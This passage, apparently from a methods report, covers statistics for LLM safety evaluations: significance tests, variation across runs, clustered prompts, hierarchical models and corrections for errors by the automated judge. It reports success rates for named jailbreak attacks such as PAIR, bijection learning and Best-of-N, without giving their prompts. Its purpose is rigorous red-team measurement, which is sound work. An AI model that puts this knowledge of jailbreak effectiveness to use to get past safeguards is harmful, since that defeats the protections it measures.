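The two studies are compatible because they simulate different null hypotheses. To create real data without a true difference, Arawjo randomly swapped the two methods' scores on each item, which makes the differences symmetric, as the Wilcoxon test assumes. His synthetic data also appear to give both methods the same distribution when there is no true difference. Earlier studies by Parapar and colleagues favoured the Wilcoxon test, which Urbano similarly attributes to their drawing both sets of scores from the same model. Arawjo's results show that the test is reliable when two methods are interchangeable, but they do not cover defences that have the same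 mean harmfulness and different patterns of failure.

Arawjo acknowledges that there was no clear winner. He chose the Wilcoxon test because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is familiar to researchers in many fields. The second reason is weakened by the test's assumption that the differences are symmetrically distributed. His choice also means that evalstats reports a Wilcoxon p-value beside a confidence interval for the mean difference, and the two can disagree. In the defence example, the p-value would be tiny while the interval included zero. Arawjo rejected the Wilcoxon test for pass-or-fail data partly because of such contradictions, and the same argument favours the t-test for graded data.

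On real benchmarks the two tests often agree. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) used both tests to compute confidence intervals for the ranks of language models. The intervals were identical when the paired units were individual questions or variants of a prompt, and differed only when the units were whole subjects. A team can easily run both tests on its own data. If the results clearly disagree, the differences are probably skewed or contain a few extreme values, and the team should look at the individual prompts before drawing a conclusion.

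### Checking for normality first

Testing the differences for normality is a poor way to choose between the t-test and the Wilcoxon test for benchmark scores, although the common advice is to use the t-test if they pass and the Wilcoxon test if they fail. Ten of the 25 textbooks in Urbano's review include a table or decision tree for choosing a test, and most of these separate parametric from non-parametric methods or sort tests by type of scale. Harmfulness scores are bounded and usually take only a few values, so they cannot be exactly normal. A normality test will almost always detect this with hundreds of prompts, but the mean is then usually close enough to normal for the t-test. When there are only ten prompts and the shape matters most, a normality test has little power to detect a problem.

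The procedure also selects the test that handles skewed data worst. In the defence example, the differences take only three values, so any standard normality test would reject normality. The team would then run the Wilcoxon test and report p = 0.000006 in favour of a defence that lets through ten additional fully harmful answers. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* similarly recommends a robust or non-parametric test such as Wilcoxon when the distribution may not be normal or even symmetric, but Urbano's results suggest the opposite for asymmetric differences.

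Testing for symmetry instead would not solve the problem, because a non-significant result would not prove symmetry. *Time for a change* notes that strict use of the signed-rank test would require a symmetry test first, but that researchers skip it in practice.

A team should instead choose the test before it sees the results, based on the quantity it wants to compare. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that selects a test based only on whether the data are paired and whether the scores are binary or numeric, without checking for normality. For paired numeric scores, it runs a paired t-test. Kotawala likewise recommends testing the mean difference in graded scores with a paired t-test or a paired bootstrap.

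The t-test still needs care when a small sample is strongly skewed. With 50 pairs and a skewness of 3, its false alarm rate was 7.5%, so a p-value of 0.04 is weaker evidence than it appears. A permutation test that flips the signs of the actual differences, not their ranks, is a useful check. In the defence example it gives p of about 0.7, like the t-test. The team can also check whether the conclusion changes without the one or two largest differences. If it does, the paper should describe the prompts that produced them.

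### Rating scales and pass-or-fail scores

The Wilcoxon test is popular for ratings from 1 to 5. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it to compare system configurations on 585 questions. The paper's stated reason is that the test uses the direction and relative size of the differences, not their exact values, and so suits ordered ratings that are not normally distributed.

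This solves only part of the problem with ordered ratings. The test still subtracts one rating from another and ranks the differences, so a change from 5 to 4 counts the same as a change from 2 to 1. This is reasonable only if the steps on the scale are comparable. Urbano cites a textbook by Conover, which says that the differences can be ordered only if the original scores are more than ordered labels. If a team doesn't trust the distances between ratings at all, it can use the sign test, or choose a threshold and run McNemar's test.

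On a five-point scale, nonzero differences can have only four sizes, so many are tied and ranking them adds little information. In Arawjo's results for such ratings, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test differ in power by only two percentage points. The t-test is therefore a natural choice if the average rating is meaningful enough to report. The study with 585 questions also reports the mean difference and the number of wins, ties and losses for each comparison. Reporting these is good practice with either test, because readers can then see when a method wins on most questions but has the worse average.

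For pass-or-fail scores, every nonzero difference has the same size. All the ranks are tied, and the exact signed-rank test is the same as the sign test and the exact McNemar test. The normal approximation without a continuity correction reduces to

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of discordant prompts in each direction. This is the square root of the uncorrected chi-square statistic for McNemar's test. For the earlier case with 18 and 4 discordant prompts, both give p = 0.003. The normal approximation probably explains why the Wilcoxon test had slightly more power than the mid-p test in Arawjo's simulations, since software usually applies it when there are ties. A paper that reports a Wilcoxon test on pass-or-fail scores has therefore not made a serious error, but naming McNemar's test would be clearer.

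### One summary score per dataset or target model

In 2006, Janez Demšar recommended the signed-rank test for comparing two machine-learning classifiers over several datasets, with one score per classifier and dataset. His advice became standard in the field. The same advice fits safety research that compares two defences over several target models or benchmarks, as in the example with eight models.

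*Time for a change* repeats two of his reasons. The first is that the Wilcoxon test is robust to outliers. If the largest improvement among the eight models had been 60 points instead of 9, the mean difference would rise from 3.1 to 9.5 points. The standard deviation would rise even more, so the t-test's p-value would go from 0.09 to 0.24. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.11, because the largest difference has rank 8 in both cases.

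The other reason is that differences on separate datasets may not be comparable in exact size. Five points on an easy benchmark may mean something different from five points on a hard one. The signed-rank test only needs to rank the differences by size, but even that ranking can be doubtful. A fall in ASR from 95% to 86% (9 points) ranks above a fall from 10% to 3% (7 points), although the first removes less than 10% of the successful attacks and the second removes 70%.

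The main criticism of Demšar's advice is again the symmetry assumption, which nobody can verify with eight or ten datasets. But skewness inflates the Wilcoxon test's false alarm rate much less in small samples than in large ones, and the t-test has problems too. The signed-rank test is therefore easier to defend for 10 target models than for 500 prompts. It is a reasonable choice when one unusual model could dominate the mean, while the t-test is better when the question is about the average over models. With so few models, the paper should also report every difference, because readers can learn more from these than from either p-value.

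Both tests treat the models as independent draws from a larger population of models, but three versions of the same model family do not provide three independent results. Both also give each model the same weight, even if the team used 50 prompts for one and 1,000 for another. A difference can be non-significant over eight models but highly significant on individual models, because the test over all eight concerns whether the difference extends to other models, while the tests on individual models concern whether it extends to new prompts for the same model. For more than two defences, Demšar recommended Friedman's test, which, like Wilcoxon's, uses ranks.

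### The rank-sum test for unpaired scores

The *Wilcoxon rank-sum test*, also known as the Mann–Whitney test, has a similar name but is for unpaired data. It ranks the scores of both methods together and compares their rank sums, whereas the signed-rank test ranks the differences within pairs. Using one test in place of the other can completely change the result.

Suppose the ASRs behind the eight differences were 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10% with defence A and, in the same model order, 71, 64, 56, 47, 38, 31, 13 and 15% with defence B. The rank-sum test gives p of about 0.88, compared with 0.11 for the signed-rank test. The rank-sum test ignores which scores come from the same model, so the large variation between models obscures the smaller differences between the defences.

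The rank-sum test is suitable when each method has its own prompts. It responds to whether a random score from one group tends to be higher than a random score from the other, so it does not test means either. For comparing mean harmfulness between unpaired groups, Welch's t-test is the better choice. It allows the two groups to have different variances, and Ackerman and colleagues' software runs it.

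## Repeated runs and related prompts

A single run of a benchmark gives one verdict per prompt, so it cannot show how many verdicts would change on another run. Repeated runs can show this, but they reuse the same prompts, so a significance test that treats their results as coming from new prompts overstates the evidence. A test also overstates the evidence if it treats rewordings or translations of one request as independent prompts.

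### What a single run hides

A team can repeat a small part of an evaluation or nearly all of it. The earlier in the process the repetition starts, the more sources of variation it captures.

| Repeated from | What stays the same | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Prompts, attack, responses | Judge |
| The response | Prompts, attack, model | Judge and response sampling |
| The attack search | Prompts, model | Judge, response sampling and search |
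| The training of the defence | Prompts, training method | Judge, response sampling, search and training |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating complete runs. Multiple responses from one run depend on the same attack search, so they don't show how the result would change with another search. Repeating runs on a single list of prompts also cannot capture the variation due to the choice of prompts, which the analyst has to estimate from the differences between prompts.

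### How often safety results change

*The Instability of Safety*, the source of the flip rates at the start of the report, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without any attack, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

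A request counts as a flip even if it gets 19 refusals and only one partial answer, so the flip rate doesn't measure how much the overall success rate varies. More flips would also appear with more repetitions. The labels matter too, as the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when the study counted partial answers as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a benchmark without them would probably have a lower flip rate.

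Rerunning an attack search can change which prompts it succeeds on. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same search against an undefended model with three different seeds. The correlation between which prompts succeeded in one run and in another averaged 0.62. Two independent sets of verdicts on identical responses had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search rather than the grader.

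In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks with five seeds each to measure how much the success rate varies. For most configurations, the highest and lowest rates were at most 20 points apart, but for one they were 50 points apart. The test set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. If every prompt had a 50% chance of success, the highest and lowest rates from five runs would typically differ by about 37 points by chance. The success rate on a benchmark of 200 prompts should vary much less. The small test set also weakens their conclusion that papers can leave out the seed when they only rank attacks.

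The judge's temperature had a larger effect. Monteuuis and colleagues also used a strict rule that counts a response as a success only if the judge calls it harmful ten times in a row. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the success rate under this rule by 15 to 54 points. The rule magnifies small inconsistencies, because a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time meets this standard only 35% of the time. The verdicts never changed at temperature 0, though they could still be wrong.

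By contrast, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that running some models through an outside service instead of locally changed the attack success rate by at most 1% to 3%. This comparison measures only randomness in running the models, not in searching for new attacks. Individual results may still have flipped often between success and failure, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate.

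### What several responses per prompt can achieve

In Miller's formula, Var(x) is the variance from the choice of prompts and E[σ²] the variance from the responses. If the team averages K responses per prompt, the variance of the overall rate becomes

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Repetition shrinks only the second term. Miller works through a case where the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so K responses leave

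(1 + 2/K) / 3

of the variance with one response. Two responses remove a third of it and four remove half. Even unlimited responses cannot remove more than two-thirds.

On other benchmarks, the reduction in variance from averaging several responses per prompt depends on ρ, the share of the single-response variance that comes from differences between prompts. Averaging K responses reduces the variance to ρ + (1 − ρ)/K of its single-response value. In Miller's example, ρ is 1/3. ρ is also the correlation between the scores of two independent runs, so the correlation of 0.62 from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* is a more realistic value for repeated attack searches.

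| Runs per prompt | Variance left, evenly spread difficulty (ρ = 0.33) | Variance left, repeated attack search (ρ = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 81% |
| 3 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 47% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 62% |

With ρ at 0.62, even unlimited repeated runs would cut the standard error by only 21%, so new prompts are more useful than new runs if the team can get them.

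A team can estimate both parts from its own results. Suppose it runs an attack three times on 100 prompts. Ten prompts succeed in all three runs, ten in two, ten in one, and 70 in none, for a success rate of 20%. For each prompt, the variance between its three results is 1/3 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The average over all 100 prompts is E[σ²] = 0.067. The variance of the 100 prompt averages is 0.117, which includes a third of E[σ²], or 0.022. Subtracting that leaves Var(x) = 0.095, so ρ is about 0.59.

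This calculation leaves out any shift that a seed causes on many prompts at once. The team can check for such a shift by comparing the totals of the three runs. Random variation on individual prompts alone would give the totals a standard deviation of about 2.6 successes, so totals of 12, 20 and 28 would suggest a shift.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to 0 removes response variance because the model always picks its most probable next word, but Miller advises against it unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. His example is a true-or-false test that the model answers in one word, with probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every question with a probability above 0.5 scores 1 and every other question scores 0. This removes the response variance of 1/6 but triples the variance between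 questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for single answers at temperature 1, and the team can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated answers.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0. In a safety test, such a shift can hide a weakness. A model that complied with each harmful request 30% of the time in normal use could refuse all of them at temperature 0.

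Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences when graphics processors handle many requests at once. The judge's label still changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. The judge itself caused some of these changes. It ran at a temperature of 1.0 and gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five responses were identical.

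For multiple-choice tests, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model, which removes the response variance without changing the temperature. This rarely works for harmful requests, because the judge needs a full response. For these, the practical option is to keep the temperature used in deployment and collect several responses per prompt.

### Why 500 rows are not 500 independent results

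Suppose a team writes ten variants of each of 50 harmful requests and records 500 results. Variants of one request form a cluster, since they tend to succeed or fail together. The *intra-cluster correlation*, also written ρ, is 0 if results in a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical. With m results per cluster, the true variance of the average is larger than the formula for independent rows gives by a factor called the *design effect*:

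1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 rows carry as much information as about 91 independent prompts (500/5.5). For a success rate of 20%, the formula for independent rows gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, but the correct value is 4.2. If the gaps between two equally good defences had the same correlation, a test that treated the rows as independent would find a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

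Writing more variants of each request adds little information. With 50 requests and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between variants of the same request, 100 variants of each would give 5,000 rows but only as much information as 99 independent prompts. No number of variants can raise that equivalent above 50/ρ, or 100.

Three runs of 100 prompts have the same clustered structure, with three results per prompt. With the ρ of 0.59 from the earlier example, the design effect is 2.2, so the 300 rows provide about as much information as 138 independent prompts. The standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 if the team treats the rows as independent and 4.0 if it runs the attack only once. These figures apply to conclusions about new prompts. For conclusions about only the 100 tested prompts, differences in prompt difficulty are not a source of random error, and averaging three runs cuts the variance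 from response randomness to a third of its single-run value.

Published tests contain this error too. *The Instability of Safety* uses a rank test to show that temperature affects stability, and reports a chi-square statistic of 397. The reported effect size implies that the test treated 3,504 rows as independent (876 requests times four models), although all four models answered the same requests. The conclusion still holds, because the design effect for clusters of four cannot exceed 4, and dividing the statistic by 4 gives about 99, which would still be highly significant.

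When two defences face the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between their score gaps on prompts in the same cluster. This can be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, because subtracting one defence's score from the other's removes the difficulty that a prompt has for both.

### Averaging, clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

The simplest remedy is to average before testing. The team computes the gap between the two defences on every variant, averages the ten gaps for each request, and runs a paired t-test on the 50 averages. When every request has the same number of variants, this loses nothing in a comparison of means, because the variation between variants still contributes to the spread of the averages. If one request has two variants and another has 20, averaging gives both requests the same weight, which may not be what the team wants.

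*Clustered standard errors* keep the individual rows and correct the standard error instead. If d is the gap on one row and d̄ the mean gap over all n rows, Miller's formula amounts to

SE = √( Σ (sum of d − d̄ within a cluster)² ) / n,

where Σ adds up the clusters. If the deviations in a cluster point in the same direction, their sum is large and so is its square. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel. The method therefore needs no separate estimate of ρ. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three general benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. The last column converts his ratios into an equivalent number of independent questions.

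| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Of the three, MGSM is the closest to a safety benchmark that includes translations of its harmful requests. Its ratio implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.5 in the earlier example may be too high for translations. The correction can also be small, as it is for RACE-H. A team cannot know in advance how large the correction will be, so it should make the correction whenever its prompts are related.

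The *cluster bootstrap* repeatedly resamples whole requests with replacement, keeping each request's variants and runs together, and recomputes the gap for each resample. It suits measures without a simple standard error, such as a ratio of two success rates. Resampling individual rows instead would wrongly treat them as independent.

All three methods require choosing the right cluster. If the 50 requests come from only five scenarios and requests within a scenario produce similar results, the scenario is the cluster.

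### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap work well with many clusters, but with few clusters they produce intervals that are too narrow. With five clusters of equal size, the clustered standard error is on average only about √(4/5) of its correct value, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 does not account for the uncertainty of an estimate based on five values. Even if the cluster averages are normally distributed, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 85% of the time. The bootstrap has a similar problem, since five clusters allow only 126 different resamples.

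A t-test on the cluster averages corrects both errors. With five clusters, it uses a multiplier of 2.78, and the interval is wide because five clusters contain little information. But like the Wald interval, it has zero width if all five averages are 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered datasets and found that intervals based on the central limit theorem were too narrow, with or without an adjustment for clustering. Only a Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. A parameter d controls how similar the clusters are, and the intra-cluster correlation is 1/(1 + d). The data came from the distributions that the model assumed, as in their other main simulations, but the result still supports using such a model when there are few clusters and the rates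 are close to zero, where the t-test is weakest.

### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* describes all the levels of the data at once. In a simple version, the log-odds of a successful attack are the sum of an average for the defence and an adjustment for the prompt. The model treats the prompt adjustments as draws from a normal distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data. A team can add adjustments for the category of harm, the attack seed or the training seed.

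Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model. In their data, it gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The added precision comes from further assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

Such a model also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models scored about 83% on average. The models answered each question more consistently in the task about tables than in the one about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from one question to another. Similarly, if two defences had the same attack success rate, one might always fail on a few prompts, which the developer could fix, while the other might fail occasionally on every prompt.

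Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian hierarchical model for evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group. It uses *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has little data. Small samples are needed because solving a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of *HiBayES*. When the institute compared two language models on four benchmarks, the differences it estimated with the hierarchical model were similar to those from ordinary t-tests, so a hierarchical model is not always necessary.

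Luettgau and colleagues criticise averaging before a test because it removes variation between repeats and can make results look too certain. The objection is fair if a team reduces all its prompts to one score and then treats that score as exact. It does not apply to a t-test on one average per prompt, because that test measures the variation between those averages.

A team that uses a Bayesian model must choose priors and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. The priors can strongly affect the results when samples are small. In one example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of coding tasks and 84% of reasoning tasks. The prior in the Bayesian model gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains was below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two results lay about 0.9 on either side of their midpoint. The data outweighed the prior because there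 were thousands of answers, but with only 20 per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates close together. A team with few clusters should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

A t-test on prompt averages is enough for most comparisons of two defences and is easier for readers to check. A hierarchical model is worth the effort when the groups are small or unequal, or when results vary at several levels, such as prompts and training seeds.

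### Reporting an attack over its settings

Many attacks have settings that the user must choose, and a paper often reports only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report success over the whole range of settings tested. They propose two measures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

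so it is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. *Union Coverage* is the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds.

They tested nine settings of the attack PAIR and 36 of another attack, bijection learning, on 100 HarmBench prompts.

| Attack | Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
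| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best setting of bijection learning was about five times as successful as the average setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, a developer who saw only the best rate of 17% would not know that other settings worked on another 26 prompts.

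Maple and colleagues agree that papers should report the rate for the best setting, but note that this rate misses the prompts on which only other settings work. They are responding to the objection that the best rate is the one that matters because an attacker will use the best setting. They also expect that covering several settings will add little work, because researchers have usually tried several already.

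Both measures depend on which settings the researchers include. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Without them, the mean would be 21% and the VSM would fall from 0.86 to 0.59, although the attack would be the same. Union Coverage also counts more attempts per prompt than the best ASR does, which raises the rate even if every attempt uses the same setting. A fairer baseline for 36 settings would be 36 attempts with the best setting. The study collected only one response per prompt for each setting of bijection learning, so its data cannot separate the effect of the settings from random variation between responses.

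Despite these problems, a paper should still list every setting tested and give the success rate for each, so that readers can compute whichever summary they need. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise warns that one reported rate may reflect only one configuration of an attack. To compare two attacks across their settings, a team can average each prompt's results over all settings and then run a paired test on these averages.

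### What five seeds can establish

The measurements above cover responses, judges and attack searches, but give no estimate of how much retraining changes a defence. A team that wants to compare two training methods has to measure this itself. Suppose it trains each defence with five seeds, runs a new attack search against each of the ten models, and uses the same 200 prompts throughout. The average success rates are 20% and 13%, and within each method the five rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% interval for the 7-point gap then extends

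2.31 × 3 × √(2/5) = 4.4 points

on either side, where 2.31 is the multiplier from the t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.006. This is good evidence that the second method produces safer models on average, for this base model, training data and attack, and on these 200 prompts.

Extending the conclusion to new prompts requires a second standard error, calculated from how much the gap varies across prompts after averaging over seeds. If this is 2 points and the one from the seeds is 1.9, the combined standard error is √(2² + 1.9²), or 2.8 points. The gap is still about 2.5 standard errors. This calculation counts the response noise twice, so the combined standard error is slightly too large. Reducing the uncertainty from both training and the choice of prompts requires more seeds as well as more prompts.

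Five seeds give only a rough idea of how much a training method varies. If the rates are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true value from 1.8 to 8.6 points. A claim that one method is more consistent than another therefore needs many more seeds than a claim about the average.

Rare training failures are even harder to detect. If 10% of training runs produced a badly broken defence, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no failures in five runs with different seeds. After five good runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs is still 45%. A developer who plans to deploy a particular trained model should test that model thoroughly, because a good average over five others does not show that the deployed model is safe.

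## Correcting for errors made by the automated judge

The tests in the previous sections treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but automated judges make mistakes. If a judge's error rates differ between two equally safe models, the models' measured success rates can differ too, and the gap can be statistically significant. Evaluators can estimate the error rates by labelling a random sample of responses by hand, then use these estimates to correct each success rate and its confidence interval.

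### How judge errors shift a success rate

Let α be the true success probability, meaning the share of responses that count as successes under the criterion the team cares about. The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of these successes that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Adding the correct and the wrong flags gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

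expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. With α = 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the expected ASR is 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

If the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for both methods, the expected gap between their measured scores is (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15% turns a 10-point gap into 7.5 points. This reduces the test's power, but two equally good methods still have the same expected score.

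This protection is lost when the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge is 80% accurate on both systems and the attack truly succeeds half the time on each. The expected success rates measured by the judge are nevertheless 46% and 60%, which imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
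| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

With 500 different prompts for each system, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the false 14-point gap has a z of about 4.5. Adding prompts only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, since z would be 2.0 with 100 prompts and 9.0 with 2,000.

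Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such differences are common. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook one harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a success, which rarely happened with other models. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates fell as responses got longer. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer should not usually make it harmless, so the judge may be making different errors on long and short responses.

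### Rankings that change with the judge

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks. They tested each attack with 50 requests on three target models, for a total of 150 cases per attack. Two of the judges, a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases and the language model Qwen3, were described earlier. The third is a small classifier trained on human preferences. The table gives the average success rates for four of the attacks.

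| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource language attack ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under the Qwen3 judge. Its count falls from 144 successes to 4, a difference far too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. The classifier finds far more successes than Qwen3 for this attack but far fewer for DeepInception, so strictness alone doesn't explain the disagreement between judges.

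Disagreement between two judges does not show which one is wrong. They may define success differently, and both can be accurate by their own definition. For example, only some definitions count a response that doesn't refuse but gives no useful help as a success. Even if the judges share a definition, either could be wrong. To find out which, a team needs independent labels for individual responses.

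Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of 50 low-resource language responses from one target model, Vicuna, merely translated the request back into English. The keyword rule clearly overstates this attack's success if success means useful help. But this does not validate the Qwen3 judge, which counted only three successes on Vicuna. They do not report how many of the other 19 responses answered the request, and they had not checked the judge against human labels. Some of the attacks also used the same Qwen3 model to write or select prompts, which may have favoured those attacks.

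The choice of judge can also change how target models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4 and a much smaller Mistral model to judge responses from two target models, and the success rates were very similar under both judges. The choice between these two judges therefore seems to matter little, but they could share the same errors, so their agreement does not show that either is accurate.

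### False positives add up over attempts

The more attempts an attack gets, the more chances the judge has to mistake a failure for a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each request receives 50 independent failed responses, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would still count about 39.5% of requests as successes, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395. Giving each attack the same number of attempts reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the judge may mistake one attack's failures for successes more often than another's.

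Human checks should cover the same outcome that the paper reports. If a prompt counts as broken when any of 50 responses succeeds, the human label should record whether any of those 50 truly succeeded. A judge that is 99% accurate on single responses can still be very inaccurate about whether a set of 50 contains a success.

### Measured error rates

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compared six older judges with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of responses. A keyword rule and two other open judges agreed on about 80%, but the keyword rule had a false-positive rate of 23%. A classifier based on the language model BERT missed 74% of the successful attacks.

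The study recommends choosing a judge with few false positives, even if it misses some successful attacks. This is a cautious choice when a paper claims that an attack works. But when a developer claims that a defence works, missed attacks are the more dangerous error, because they make the defence look safer than it is.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) checked judges on 279 conversations labelled by two cybersecurity PhD students. It estimates a false-positive rate of about 12% and a false-negative rate of about 15%, and concludes that the measured ASR should be within about 2.5 points of the true one. With these error rates, the formula above gives a bias of 0.12 − 0.27α, which stays within 2.5 points only if the true ASR, α, is between about 35% and 54%. For a defence with a true ASR of 2%, the expected measured ASR would be 13.5%.

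These error rates also pool eight pairs of attacker and target models, with an average of only 35 conversations per pair. They cannot show whether the judge's error rates are the same for every pair, which must be known to compare the pairs. *MetaBreak* (2025) reported one judge's errors separately for each attack. The judge made no errors on an attack whose results were mostly clear refusals or obvious successes, but it had a notable rate of false positives on every other attack.

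*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to study how judges' accuracy differs across attacks and target models. It ran five attacks, including plain requests, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. People then rated responses that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The study compared four other judges on a set that balanced harmful and harmless responses within each combination of attack and target model. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the type of request, and on average it was only slightly better than a coin flip. False positives especially benefited Best-of-N, an attack that can try a prompt up to 10,000 times.

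The coin-flip result does not apply to the full set of responses in a normal benchmark. One judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample as harmful, whereas most failed attacks produce refusals that are easy to recognise. The sample also cannot show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed, because people did not label the responses it rejected.

The study corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back successful attacks the judge missed, so the corrected rate is too low if it missed any. The paper's figures for the sample also conflict. It says 1,437 responses, or 78%, were harmful, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%.

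### Working backwards from the error rates

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true success probability:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this estimator, which dates from 1978, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. For the two systems above, the estimator gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 50%. When the judge is poor, TPR − FPR is close to zero, so small errors in the numerator have a large effect on the corrected estimate.

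The team must estimate the error rates separately for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one shared set of error rates to compare models, since even a small remaining bias can make one of two nearly tied models falsely appear better. In the example, using the pooled TPR of 83% and the pooled FPR of 23% for both systems gives corrected rates of 38% and 62%, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

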